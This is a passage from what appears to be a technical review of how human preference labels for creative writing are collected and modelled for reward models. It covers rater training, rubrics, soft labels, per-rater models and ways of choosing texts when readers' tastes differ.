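That is a good result for half an hour's work, but selection may explain much of it. Thirty of the 48 trainees failed, and Attali did not measure how well anyone scored before the training. Among those who passed, trainees who did better in training were also more accurate later (a correlation of 0.73). The rubric may have mattered little. Trainees typically spent less than five minutes on the written materials before they started scoring, and those who spent longer did no better.

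Cushing Weigle (1998), in *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, measured raters before and after training. Eight experienced and eight inexperienced raters scored essays from an English placement test at the University of California, Los Angeles. The inexperienced raters were less consistent than the experienced ones before training, but about as consistent after it. Some raters remained harsher than others, which matters for examination marks but not for preference pairs.

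Group discussion seems to add little to this kind of training. Raczynski (2014), in a doctoral dissertation on training raters for a statewide writing test, randomly assigned 66 raters to two methods. Some discussed sample essays in groups led by a trainer, while the others worked through the same material alone and met a trainer individually. All of them then scored 50 essays by tenth-grade students for ideas, organisation, style and conventions. The discussion groups matched the experts' scores no more often than the other raters did, although Raczynski had expected them to. But these raters only had to learn a standard that the experts had already set. Raters who have to work out a standard together might gain more from discussion.

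### Agreement reached by judging less

Raters can also agree more because they have been asked to judge less. If a developer tells them to prefer whichever story has fewer spelling mistakes, they will hardly ever disagree, but their labels will be a poor guide to which story is better. In testing terms, the labels become more reliable (repeatable) but less valid (a worse measure of what they were meant to measure).

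This is a particular danger for reward models. Suppose the scores of raters who judge freely correlate at 0.30 because the raters share a sense of quality. A checklist then raises that correlation to 0.80, but even a checklist score free of rater error correlates at only 0.50 with quality.

| Ratings | Correlation with quality, judging freely | Correlation with quality, using the checklist |
|---|---|---|
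| One rater | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Average of 12 raters | 0.91 | 0.49 |

The checklist does a little harm for a single rater, but it nearly halves the correlation for the average of the raters. Averaging would have removed most of the errors made by raters working without it, but can't restore what the checklist leaves out. A pooled reward model learns something close to an average, so the checklist could harm it most.

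Psychologists encountered this problem when they trained people to rate performance at work. Raczynski describes a 1980 experiment by Bernardin and Pence in which 72 students rated college instructors. One group learned to avoid suspicious patterns, such as giving mostly high scores or giving an instructor similar scores for everything. Their ratings showed fewer of these patterns but matched an independent panel's ratings less closely than untrained students' ratings did. Pulakos got a similar result in 1984 with 108 students. Training worked much better when it showed raters examples of good and bad performance. Woehr and Huffcutt's 1994 review of 29 studies confirmed that this method greatly improved accuracy.

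Developers who dismiss raters for disagreeing too often may be repeating the mistake, since a rater can keep the job by guessing what the others will choose. Experience may encourage shortcuts too. In Attali's study, experienced raters' scores depended more on essay length than new raters' scores did. This is a reason to check for shortcuts, though not proof of them, because longer essays are often better.

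"Accuracy" in these studies means agreement with a panel of experts, so training on examples teaches raters the panel's shared taste as well as its sense of quality. This suits a developer who wants many labels that reflect the taste of a few editors, as Stiennon and colleagues did when they trained raters to apply the researchers' own standard for summaries.

### Written reasons and merged comments

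Asking raters to explain their choices can discourage snap judgements and help reviewers resolve disagreements. *OSReward* (2026), which collected judgements of AI agents that operate computers, required a written reason for each verdict for both purposes. Three people judged each case, and a more experienced reviewer settled disputes. Having a reviewer decide works well when there is a fact to establish, such as whether the agent completed its task. But if two readers disagree about a story because one of them dislikes irony, the reviewer's decision only adds a third person's taste.

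In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had three raters compare the texts in each of 350 pairs of creative writing and list specific reasons for their choice. A language model merged the raters' comments into one list. The researchers dropped every pair on which the raters disagreed, which left 207, so the merged comments record what raters think when they agree. Merging comments from the other 143 pairs would have been harder, because a list that both praises and criticises a story's long sentences gives a reward model nothing to learn.

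Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on reasons, using an existing set of general, coding and science questions. The reward model received credit only if it chose the better answer, and extra credit if its reasons also matched those people had given. A writing model trained with it scored 69.1% on the creative writing part of an automatic benchmark, compared with 62.0% when the reward model had learned from choices alone.

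Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the reward model trained on reasons checking more carefully whether a text meets the prompt's requirements, such as word limits and things it must include. The improvement probably has little to do with taste. On the 207 creative writing pairs, that model reproduced only 25% of the raters' reasons, up from 24% before training. Training on choices alone lowered the figure to 17%, so the written reasons mainly kept the model from getting worse.

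Li and colleagues also had screenwriters explain their choices on the 500 story pairs used for testing. Reasons like these could show whether two screenwriters who disagree have noticed different things or want different things, but the paper doesn't use them for that.

### How much of a shared preference can be put into words

A rubric can only settle a disagreement if the relevant preference can be written down. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of people's preferences can be. They collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields, including fiction, humour, law and mathematics, with 317 million judgements that people had already made for their own purposes, such as votes, prizes and decisions to publish. From these they built 42 prediction tasks, such as predicting which stories get the most upvotes.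 They divide a preference into four parts:

preference = what a program can check + what a rubric can state + shared preference that neither captures + noise and personal preference

To measure the first three parts, they trained three kinds of model for each task. The first used only the results of computer programs that check things such as how a story is divided into paragraphs. The second also used a language model's marks on written criteria, such as whether the rhythm holds when the text is read aloud. Other language models had proposed these criteria from examples of texts that people did and didn't like. The third learned from the marks and, like an ordinary reward model, from the texts themselves.

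Spangher and colleagues measured each model's accuracy by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen other one. Chance is 0.5, so the share of predictable preference that can be put into words is

share = (AUC of the rubric model − 0.5) / (AUC of the full model − 0.5)

This share was between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review, and the researchers were surprised that humour was at the upper end. For upvotes on r/WritingPrompts, the forum that LitBench also used, the rubric model's AUC was 0.607 with 8 criteria and 0.665 with 144. The researchers estimate that adding more criteria would not raise it above 0.668. The full model's AUC was 0.79, so the share was 57%.

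That 57% may be too low, because the full model can also learn from features unrelated to quality. As the researchers corrected for more of these, the full model's AUC fell towards 0.73. If the correction left the rubric model's AUC unchanged, the share would be 72%. So criteria capture well over half, but not all, of what a model can predict about this crowd's taste.

A rubric for human raters would probably capture less. Nobody can keep 144 criteria in mind while reading a story, and a person writing a rubric doesn't have thousands of labelled examples to derive it from.

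For lists of the best stories chosen by experts, the rubric model did as well as the full model. Across 28 tasks, criteria tended to miss more of the preference when more people were involved in each decision. But experts' selections were often also the hardest to predict, so the full model may have failed to learn what else the experts were responding to. The results therefore don't establish that experts, unlike crowds, choose by standards they can state.

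The study does not measure personal taste, which its formula groups with noise in the last term. Most of the labels also combine many people's judgements or record an institution's decision. A reader with an unusual but easily described taste, such as a liking for lots of dialogue, might be able to put nearly all of it into words, while another might not be able to explain their choices at all.

To find out what the criteria had missed, two people read 50 texts per task that the full model had scored much higher than the rubric model. The texts tended to be clearly written, to contain a twist or to do something new. The readers could name these qualities but often couldn't describe them more precisely. A rubric instruction such as "be original" doesn't help a rater decide which of two stories is more original.

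Choosing texts by rubric may therefore lose some of what readers like. Of 22 stories for one prompt about a necromancer, the rubric model ranked a scene between a master and an apprentice highest. Half of the scene was dialogue, and it got full marks for rising tension and payoff. The full model's top choice was a first-person account with no dialogue and a stronger voice. Each model ranked the other's top choice about tenth. No readers compared these two stories, but the researchers checked such choices against readers' votes on stories written by people. When the models picked different stories for the same prompt, the full model's pick was the readers' favourite one and a half times as often as the rubric model's.

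Adding rules doesn't always help people agree either. Spangher and colleagues cite research on food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Having inspectors review one another's work reduced the disagreement, while adding rules did not.

### When an expert's stated criteria don't help

One expert's criteria might be easier to write down than a crowd's, since the developer can ask the expert. Lin and colleagues asked the nine experts who had scored business proposals to describe their professional backgrounds, explain how they scored qualities such as innovativeness, and give reasons for their scores on a few examples. They then adjusted a language model to imitate each expert, using different amounts of this information.

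| Information about the expert | Average share of scores matched exactly |
|---|---|
| Background only | 29% |
| Background and stated criteria | 26% |
| Background, criteria and reasons | 24% |

Adding the criteria lowered accuracy for seven experts, raised it for one and made no difference for another. If the criteria had no effect, a split this lopsided would still occur by chance about one time in 14. Most of the drops were below 5 points, but one was 13.

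Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts relied on knowledge they couldn't put into words. They also note that the experts described their criteria some time after scoring the proposals, so the descriptions may have been rationalisations. The method may also have been at fault. The researchers edited the internal parameters of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, using a technique that others had developed mainly for changing facts stored in a model. A stronger model that read the criteria before scoring might use them better. The proposals were not literary writing, but the result fits with *LiteraryTaste*, where readers' stated tastes did little to help predict their choices. The result is a good reason to test an expert's criteria against the expert's own labels before asking other raters to follow them.

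### A rubric that improved stories

Rubrics can still improve writing when a developer uses them to train a model directly. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to write fiction without human labels. An unchanged copy of the model compared the stories in pairs, using written criteria. The researchers started with one criterion, whether the story followed the prompt, and added another every 100 steps until there were 13. The newest criterion always counted for half the reward.

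Three professionals with experience of creative writing then compared 500 of the trained model's stories with stories by the original model, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. Any two of them agreed on 77% to 85% of the comparisons, and their kappa was 0.548, compared with 0.14 for the readers in *LiteraryTaste*.

This is strong evidence that a rubric can improve a weak writing model, but much weaker evidence that a rubric makes raters agree. The professionals answered questions about plot, originality and other qualities as well as choosing the better story, but no other group judged the same pairs without those questions. They were also comparing a model's stories with those of an improved version of the same model, which makes agreement easier.

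The experiment also shows how a rubric can fail. When Motwani and colleagues trained the model on one criterion for 200 steps, its stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined. When they used all the criteria from the start and had the judge mark each story, the marks kept rising after the stories stopped improving. Some of those stories contained stray characters and non-English words.

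Much of the improvement came from comparing stories instead of marking them. With another language model as judge, the full method beat the original model 73.9% of the time. Comparisons without the gradual schedule beat it 69.6% of the time, and marks with the schedule 55.7%. On health questions, marks worked almost as well as comparisons. Motwani and colleagues explain that it is easier to verify whether an answer lists a drug's side effects than whether a story has a clear plot. A criterion for fiction can help a judge choose between two stories without defining how good either one is.

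A rubric can also build in a group's taste. One of the 13 criteria is "Show, Don't Tell", the principle that McGurl traced to American writing programmes of the 1940s and 1950s. Raters who follow it will agree more about a story with a talkative, opinionated narrator, but only because they are all applying a criterion that penalises such narrators.

### Which disagreements criteria can settle

Written criteria help most when raters disagree because they have understood the task differently. The raters in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment rewarded summaries that copied whole sentences, and one line in the instructions could have specified whether copying was acceptable. *DocReward* (2025) reports high agreement among three raters who followed explicit rules for judging the layout and formatting of documents with nearly identical text. Rules can also settle whether a story that ignores the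 prompt should lose to a duller one that follows it.

Raters may also agree about a text's qualities but weigh them differently. Suppose two readers both find story A more original and story B clearer. One cares more about originality and picks A, while the other cares more about clarity and picks B. A rubric that counts originality double would make both pick A, even though the second reader would still rather read B.

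A developer can record why raters disagree by asking them to judge originality and clarity separately as well as choose a favourite. If they agree on the separate questions but choose different favourites, they are weighing the qualities differently, and the developer can decide later which weights to use for which readers. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) recommends recording how raters weigh different qualities. It calls the majority vote "a fragile artifact of the specific annotator sample" where agreement is near chance.

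Written criteria can't settle a dispute about whether a text meets them. One lay judge found the imitation of David Foster Wallace's long sentences unbearable, but another reader might enjoy them. Both could accept the criterion "the style suits the narrator" and still choose different texts. A more specific rule, such as a preference for short sentences, would produce agreement by overriding one reader's judgement. A rubric also can't include a preference that the rater has never managed to put into words.

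A developer can test whether a rubric removes raters' errors or their taste by having two groups label the same pairs, one with the rubric and one without. A third group, drawn from the intended readers, then choose the text they prefer from each pair. If the rubric group's labels predict the readers' choices better than the other group's, the rubric has made the labels more useful. If the rubric group's raters only agree more with each other, they are probably using less of their own judgement.

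## Training methods that keep raters' disagreement

Raters will disagree about some pairs no matter how carefully the developer instructs them. The developer then has to decide how much of that disagreement to record in the training data. The simplest methods keep only the majority's choice. Others keep the size of the split, or which raters were on each side, but they need more data about the raters.

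Suppose three editors compare the two goldfish poems. Ana and Ben prefer the rhymed poem, and Cleo prefers the one about the fish's three-second memory.

### Keeping only the winner

Majority voting turns the three votes into one label, "rhymed poem preferred", and training uses the ordinary loss:

loss = −ln sigmoid(r(rhymed) − r(memory))

This loss keeps falling as the rhymed poem's lead in score grows, exactly as it would if all three editors had agreed. Only the other training pairs keep that lead small.

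Majority voting needs at least three raters per pair, and it works well if they share a standard and disagree only because they sometimes make mistakes. If each rater independently picks the better text 80% of the time, a majority of three will be right about 90% of the time. But if one rater chose a poem because she dislikes tidy rhyme, and the other two outvote her, the vote discards her preference as if it were an error.

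*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) points out that majority labels can also contradict one another. This can happen because different people usually judge different texts. If the next rhymed poem goes to Cleo and two colleagues who share her taste, it will lose, and the labels will train the reward model both to favour rhyme and to penalise it, even though each rater was consistent.

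A developer can instead drop every pair that divides the raters. The loss stays the same, but there is less to train on. In *LiteraryTaste*, where three readers judged each pair, two readers agreed about 57% of the time. Let u be the share of unanimous pairs. In a group of three that splits, only one of the three possible pairings agrees, so

agreement between two readers = u + (1 − u)/3

If three raters judge each pair and any two of them agree 57% of the time, all three agree on about 36% of pairs. A developer who kept only the unanimous pairs would throw away almost two thirds of the data. Many of the remaining pairs would be unanimous by luck, since three raters choosing at random would all agree 25% of the time. The dropped pairs are also the close ones, which most resemble the choice between two drafts by the same writing model.

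A milder version keeps contested pairs but gives them less weight. *Beyond the Gold Standard in Analytic Automated Essay Scoring* (Gaudeau, 2025) describes earlier language research that penalised a model more for mistakes on examples where the raters had agreed. This reduces the influence of raters' errors, but also of their differences in taste.

### Soft labels

A soft label records the share of raters who chose each text. For the goldfish poems, the target is 0.67 instead of 1, and with d as the rhymed poem's lead, the loss is

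loss = −0.67 × ln sigmoid(d) − 0.33 × ln sigmoid(−d)

The loss is lowest when d is ln 2, or about 0.69, so the reward model learns to predict a close choice, with a 67% chance that a rater prefers the rhymed poem.

Entering the three votes as three separate preference pairs would give three times this loss. Training on soft labels is therefore equivalent to ordinary pooled training on every vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this loss to prove that pooled training ranks texts by Borda count.

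A target based on three votes is also rough. If readers in general are evenly divided, three of them will split two to one 75% of the time. If 90% of readers prefer the same text, three of them will still split two to one 27% of the time. Accurate soft labels for each pair require many more than three raters, although errors on similar pairs partly cancel out in training.

Soft labels record how the votes split, but not how each rater voted. Suppose three editors judge six pairs of poems, each with one rhymed and one unrhymed poem, and the rhymed poem wins every pair by two votes to one. The same editor may have dissented every time, or each editor may have dissented twice. The soft label for the rhymed poem is 0.67 on every pair in both cases. A model trained on each editor's votes could learn to predict all 18 votes if the dissenter was always the same person. If the editors took turns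 dissenting, it might do no better than always predicting a vote for rhyme, which would be right for 12 of the 18.

The table gives the probability that each editor prefers the rhymed poem, according to a model trained only on the goldfish pair until its loss is as low as possible.

| Training data | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | near 100% | near 100% | near 100% |
| Soft label | 67% | 67% | 67% |
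| Each editor's own label | near 100% | near 100% | near 0% |

The last row keeps every judgement, including mistakes. If Cleo clicked the wrong button, majority voting would have corrected the error, but in a model of Cleo, only her other choices can outweigh it.

### A separate output for each rater

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained one model with a separate final layer for each rater. The layers below, which turn a text into a list of numbers h, are common to all. Adapted to preference pairs, rater j's score for a text and the loss for a pair are

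r_j(text) = w_j · h(text)

loss = sum over the raters who judged the pair of −ln sigmoid(r_j(text that j chose) − r_j(other text))

Here w_j is a list of weights for rater j. Ana's and Cleo's labels no longer push the same score in opposite directions, and both help train the shared layers to detect rhyme. A rater who did not judge a pair adds nothing to the loss for that pair, so raters don't all have to read the same texts.

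The evidence comes from detecting hate speech rather than judging writing. In the main dataset, 18 people labelled 27,665 social media posts. Each post received about three labels, and each person labelled an average of 4,800 posts. The researchers scored three methods by F1, which combines the share of hateful posts a model finds with the share of its flagged posts that are hateful.

| Method | F1 for the majority's label | F1 for individual labels | Training time |
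|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on majority labels | 57.3 | – | 21 minutes |
| Shared model, one output per person | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22 minutes |
| A fully separate model for each person | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158 minutes |

Predicting each rater's labels separately and then taking a vote gave better predictions of the majority label than training on majority labels did. Training a fully separate model for each rater did worst, probably because some raters had labelled too few posts. The spread of the predictions for different raters also tracked real disagreement better than the usual measures of a model's uncertainty did.

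The advantage was less clear on a second dataset, in which 82 people labelled emotions in Reddit comments. The shared model with separate outputs outperformed the majority model on only two of six emotions. When the researchers kept only the 53 people with more than 1,000 labels each, it did better on four, but the margins were within the variation between runs. Preference pairs may require fewer than 1,000 labels per person. Most people had marked an emotion as present in only 2% to 4% of comments, so 1,000 labels contained few positive examples, whereas every preference pair contains a preferred text.

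A model with one output per rater has no output for a new reader, and its least active raters get the least reliable scores. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reduces the second problem by grouping raters who tend to agree and training one output per group. Across several subjective language tasks, this predicted labels better than majority voting or a model for each individual, and it took less computing. However, a rater who agrees with nobody else still has to be put in a group.

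### A predicted spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own method, distributional preference learning, does not need to know who the raters were. For each text, the reward model predicts an average score μ and a standard deviation σ, which represents how much the score varies with the rater or anything else missing from the data. When a rater prefers text A to text B,

loss = −ln Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

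where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability under the normal distribution. If A's average is 1 point higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 92%. If both are 2, the chance is 64%.

The spread of a text's score (σ) can't be estimated from one pair, because a two-to-one vote fits both a small lead with little spread and a large lead with wide spread. The model has to infer σ from how similar texts did against many others. An experimental story that sometimes loses to weak stories and sometimes beats excellent ones will get a large σ.

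The method can also measure how much disagreement a whole dataset hides:

r² = variation in μ between texts / (variation in μ between texts + average σ²)

The researchers tried this on pairs of chatbot answers that raters had judged on either helpfulness or harmlessness. r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness pairs, 0.77 for the harmlessness pairs, and 0.53 for the two sets combined, although the pairs were not labelled by criterion. A second version of the method, which predicts a probability for each of several possible scores, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 for the same sets. The pattern is the same, but r² values can be compared only within one version.

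A low r² suggests that raters may want different things, and computing it requires no extra labels. It doesn't separate taste from error, because careless judgements also widen the spread. The formula also treats the variation in the two texts' scores as independent, but it may not be. If both stories are lyrical, a reader who loves lyrical prose will like both more, and the difference between them may hardly change. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) points out that a spread can't show how much a particular person would like a text. A developer might learn from it that the memory poem divides readers, but not that Cleo is one of those who like it.

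### Learned vectors and shared taste profiles

Poddar and colleagues represent each rater by a vector, a short list of numbers z. An encoder reads several of a rater's choices and estimates z, and the reward model then scores texts for that vector. The loss has two parts:

loss = −ln sigmoid(r(preferred text, z) − r(rejected text, z)) + KL(estimate of z, common starting point)

KL measures how far the estimate for this rater is from a distribution shared by all raters. Penalizing that distance makes the encoder less likely to overfit to a few choices. The encoder outputs a range of plausible vectors, so the developer can next show the rater the pair whose answer would narrow that range most.

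The model can adapt to a new reader using only some of that reader's choices, without retraining. But to learn what those choices imply, it must first be trained on choices from many raters with different tastes. It can also fail without any obvious sign, because the reward model can reduce the second part of the loss to zero by ignoring the rater altogether.

*PAL*, a method that Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *PAL*, restricts the possibilities further. It assumes that there are a few taste profiles and that each rater is a mixture of them. In one version, with K profiles,

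rater's score = weight 1 × score under profile 1 + … + weight K × score under profile K

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Everyone's labels help train the profiles, and a new reader's labels only have to determine the weights. Suppose one profile scores the rhymed goldfish poem 2 points above the memory poem, and another scores it 2 points below. If Ana's weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the rhymed poem leads by 1.6 points for her, and the model predicts an 83% chance that she prefers it. If Cleo's weights are 0.2 and 0.8, the model predicts a 23% chance that she prefers the rhymed poem.

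Chen and colleagues proved, for a simplified version, that the number of labels each rater must give grows with the number of profiles, not with the length of the list of numbers representing a text. The result requires at least on the order of that length squared raters, or about 10,000 people for a list of 100 numbers. This is a worst-case guarantee, so fewer raters may be enough in practice.

On Reddit summaries, *PAL* predicted 91.6% of new raters' choices after only 10 pairs each, compared with about 55% for the best earlier method. But the labels followed a rule, with one group always preferring the longer summary and the other the shorter, so a few pairs were enough to work out which group a rater belonged to. The result is less relevant to literary taste than it looks, because taste involves many traits at once and real readers contradict themselves.

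*PAL* correctly predicted 70.5% of real people's choices between AI images, against 68.0% for an earlier model. It beat existing models even with a single profile, so modelling different tastes can't explain the improvement. Chen and colleagues suspect that strict rubrics removed most of the differences between raters during data collection.

This method models readers with extreme tastes poorly. It treats every rater as a mixture of profiles, so a rater's modelled preference for dialogue can't be stronger than the strongest one among the profiles. It might therefore understate the preference of the *LiteraryTaste* reader who favoured dialogue far more strongly than anyone else.

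### Stating the reason for the split

If the developer knows why raters disagree, they can add the reason to the reward model's input. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) divides the task into identifying the context and predicting the preference in that context. The loss is the usual one, but the score depends on a written context as well as the request and the text. The contexts "The reader enjoys strict rhyme" and "the reader prefers a surprising idea" could then produce opposite rankings of the goldfish poems, and both rankings would be correct.

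Their formula for a single context shows where errors can come from:

error in the predicted lead ≤ error when given the true context + change caused by guessing the wrong context

The method therefore helps only if the context is easier to identify than the preference. A context as specific as "prefers the memory poem" would make prediction trivial, but identifying that context would be as hard as identifying the preference.

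To test whether models use context, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo create more than 20,000 examples in which changing the context reverses the preference. In one, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One criterion favours an essay with nutritional facts and history, and another favours an essay about the economics of the food industry. Without the context, a reward model got 51% right, as expected from guessing. Adding the context raised that to 87%, and training on such examples raised it to 98.5%. The researchers deliberately made the examples easy to judge once the context is known, so these figures don't show how well models handle subtle differences in taste.

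They also found that a model can infer a useful profile of a user from 16 to 32 choices. For writing, such a profile has the same limits as written criteria, since some of what readers like is hard to put into words.

In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) infer reasons for preferences from data that don't include them. A language model looks at a preference pair and describes a person who would prefer the chosen text, then one who would prefer the rejected text. The researchers add these descriptions to the requests and train a writing model on both texts, so the rejected text also serves as an example of what someone might want. Another language model checked the best model's descriptions and rated 91% of them as fitting the text they were meant to explain. Three doctoral students found the descriptions for rejected texts plausible but applicable to fewer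 people.

Eight people then wrote 144 descriptions of their own needs and rated answers to them. They judged the answers better tailored after this training than after standard training on preference pairs. The method needs neither rater identities nor several raters per pair, but the motives it infers may be wrong. For example, it might infer that Cleo likes whimsy when she dislikes rhyme. The tests used questions, dialogue and memory aids, not fiction.

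### How the methods compare

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight methods on three datasets, using the same 7-billion-parameter language model for most of the methods. Only the dataset of Reddit summaries had human raters, who were the five people who had labelled the most pairs for Stiennon and colleagues' project. The six users in the P-SOUPS dataset are simulated and have deliberately opposed preferences about expertise, detail and style. The eight users in the PersonalLLM dataset are existing reward models. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), who created *PersonalLLM*, also simulate further users by mixing such models in different proportions, and say that these users do not faithfully depict human behaviour.

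The table gives the average share of each user's choices predicted correctly, with the most training data.

| Method | Reddit summaries (5 people) | PersonalLLM (8 simulated) | P-SOUPS (6 simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 65% | 62% | 51% |
| One model for everyone | 64% | 74% | 49% |
| Rater's ID added to the request | 61% | 72% | 50% |
| Vector inferred from the rater's choices | 64% | 74% | 62% |
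| A separate model for each rater | 62% | 86% | 80% |
| Vector for each rater, plus a shared one | 68% | 88% | 86% |

The method in the last row, by Xinyu Li, Lipton and Leqi, learns a vector for each known rater instead of inferring one from a few choices. It also trains on every label a second time with a vector shared by all raters, so the model learns common and individual preferences together.

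It was the most accurate method on all three datasets, but the size of its advantage depended on how much the users disagreed. It beat the single model by 37 points with simulated users who had opposing preferences, but by only 4 with real raters. With the real raters, it was also only 3 points better than a reward model that had never seen their labels. Stiennon and colleagues had trained these raters to apply one standard, so there was little personal taste to learn.

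The real raters each agreed with the majority's choice on 81% to 87% of pairs. Those figures are somewhat too high, because each rater's own vote counted towards the majority, but they are still far above the single model's 64%. On these data, a developer would therefore have more to gain from improving predictions of the common preference than from modelling individuals.

With only 1,000 training examples, the single model predicted the real raters' choices with 59% accuracy. Only one method in the last four rows did better, by one percentage point. The method that did best with more data reached 57%, and separate models reached 56%. Keeping disagreement can therefore make predictions worse when labels are scarce.

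A method with high average accuracy can also do badly for a rater who disagrees with most of the others. One simulated user in PersonalLLM agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The single model correctly predicted 35% of that user's choices, which is worse than random guessing. A separate model for that user reached 71%. The method with the best average reached only 57%, because the other users' labels still influenced the scores. A developer who cares about unusual readers should check accuracy for each rater before choosing a method.

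For each of the eight users, the method that infers a vector from choices got exactly the same accuracy as the single model. Either it had learned to ignore the vector or the table contains a copying error.

Dong and colleagues also warn of a "personalization tax", a loss of safety and reasoning ability when a reward model learns individual preferences. Training separate models on P-SOUPS lowered accuracy from 92% to 82% on a safety benchmark and from 84% to 77% on a reasoning benchmark. The single model's accuracy fell further, to 70% and 58%, so training on a narrow set of preferences is a likelier cause than personalisation. Separate models trained on the real raters' summaries lost no accuracy on either benchmark.

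The simulated users never contradict themselves, which makes individual models look better than they would with people. If an individual model matches a rater's stable taste on 86% of pairs, but the rater departs from that taste at random on 11%, the model will predict only 78% of the rater's actual choices. A pooled model that matches the same taste on 74% of pairs will predict 69%. The individual model's lead therefore shrinks from 12 points to 9, even if the rater's random departures do no damage in training. The five human raters' consistency is unknown.

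The same caution applies to results for new users, because a real person's choices would contain slips and changes of mind. One method in the comparison, trained to infer preferences from examples, predicted 83% of new simulated users' choices after 30 pairs from each user, close to the 85% achieved by models trained on a full set of labels.

### Uses on writing

Few researchers have applied these methods to writing. Essay marking would be a natural place to start, because several examiners often mark the same essay and some datasets keep their separate marks. Gaudeau proposes to train a scoring model on individual examiners' marks, using a shared model with a separate output for each examiner, similar to the design of Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues. As far as Gaudeau knew in 2025, nobody had done this. The proposal is a plan for a doctoral thesis and has no results yet.

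It identifies four English essay datasets that include usable marks from each individual rater, with between 2 and 80 raters per essay. One use for these marks would be to report how certain a score is, since three examiners who all give an essay 3 out of 5 and three who give it 1, 3 and 5 produce the same average. Combining the datasets would be difficult because "organisation" may mean something different in each rubric.

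Fiction has a much larger dataset of individual choices. In *Rushes*, Xu, Leandro and colleagues (2026) collected 44,226 choices by 8,167 people who played interactive stories written by GPT-4o. The players were unpaid volunteers from a programme for testing Xbox software. At each turning point, they usually saw four options for what should happen next and picked one, so their choices reflect what they wanted to happen, not which passage they thought better written.

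The researchers trained on the first 80% of each player's choices and tested on the rest.

| Method | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 37.7% |
| Always the most popular option | 36.4% |
| GPT-5, given the player's earlier choices | 34.2% |
| GPT-5 without them | 30.9% |
| Small language model trained on the story and options | 30.0% |
| Random choice | 25.4% |

Matrix factorisation gives each player and each option a short vector and predicts a choice from how well they match. Xu and colleagues see its lead over popularity as evidence of personal taste, but the lead is only 1.3 points and the margins of error overlap. The lead came entirely from people who had played only one story. Among those who had played at least two, popularity did slightly better, by 37.8% to 36.8%, although a method learning people's tastes should have gained from the extra history.

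Xu and colleagues also conclude that taste depends heavily on the story. They base this on the model's accuracy, which was 38.9% when it was given a player's earlier choices in the same story and 29.1% when it was given only choices from other stories. But the gap may exist because early choices are harder to predict. Players without a history in a story are usually near its beginning, where guessing the most popular option was also right only about 31% of the time.

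The dataset averages only 5.4 choices per person, probably too few to learn much about anyone. Matrix factorisation and popularity work only for options that other players have already chosen between, so neither could serve as a reward model for new drafts. The methods that read the text did worse than popularity, though GPT-5 is no longer a leading model and newer ones may do better.

### What the labels must include

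A developer can turn individual labels into majority or soft labels at any time, but can't reverse the process. The developer should therefore store each label with a rater ID, which can be anonymous, the date, and the texts in the order the rater saw them. Several raters should judge some of the pairs, to measure how much they disagree, and raters should judge some pairs again weeks later, to measure how much of that disagreement they would repeat.

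| Method | Rater identities needed | Suitable for three experts |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | no | yes, if they share a standard |
| Dropping contested pairs | no | yes, but it may waste most of the labels |
| Soft labels | no | yes, but each target is rough |
| Separate output per rater | yes | yes, with many labels from each |
| Predicted spread | no | only as a warning sign |
| Vector learned for each known rater | yes | yes, with many labels from each |
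| Vector inferred from a few choices | yes | no, it needs many varied raters |
| Shared taste profiles | yes | no, it needs many varied raters |
| Stated context | no, if the reasons are recorded | yes, if they can explain their choices |

With three experts, shared profiles save nothing, because three people with different tastes need three profiles. Separate outputs on a shared model are the natural choice. The developer can compare them with a pooled model on labels held back for testing. A model can infer a new reader's taste from 10 to 30 choices only if its training data showed how tastes vary across a population. No study has established the minimum for writing, but hundreds of raters with at least a few dozen choices each is a reasonable starting point. *Rushes* has plenty of people but too few choices from each, and the Reddit summaries in Dong and colleagues' comparison have many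 choices from only five people.

Suppose three editors can each make 500 judgements. They could all judge the same 100 pairs, repeat 50 of those a month later, and each spend the other 350 judgements on pairs that only they see. This gives 1,150 different pairs. The 150 repeats would measure the editors' average consistency to within about 6 points, and the 100 shared pairs would show whether the same editor keeps dissenting. If the editors repeat their own choices hardly more often than they agree with one another, a separate output for each editor will have little individual taste to learn, and the developer can pool the labels.

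## Choosing one text when readers want different ones

A developer who models readers' tastes separately gets several scores for each text and still has to decide what to write. In the earlier example of three stories, 45% of readers love A, 45% love B, and 10% enjoy only C. C is a compromise that the other 90% enjoy a little (0.3). The table shows what these readers would get under different rules.

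| Rule | Story | Average enjoyment | Enjoyment in the least satisfied group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average enjoyment | A or B | 0.45 | 0 |
| Majority vote on each pair | C | 0.37 | 0.3 |
| Best result for the least satisfied group | C | 0.37 | 0.3 |
| One editor, who loves A | A | 0.45 | 0 |
| Readers choose between A and B | A or B | 0.90 | 0 |
| A different story for each reader | the reader's favourite | 1.00 | 1 |

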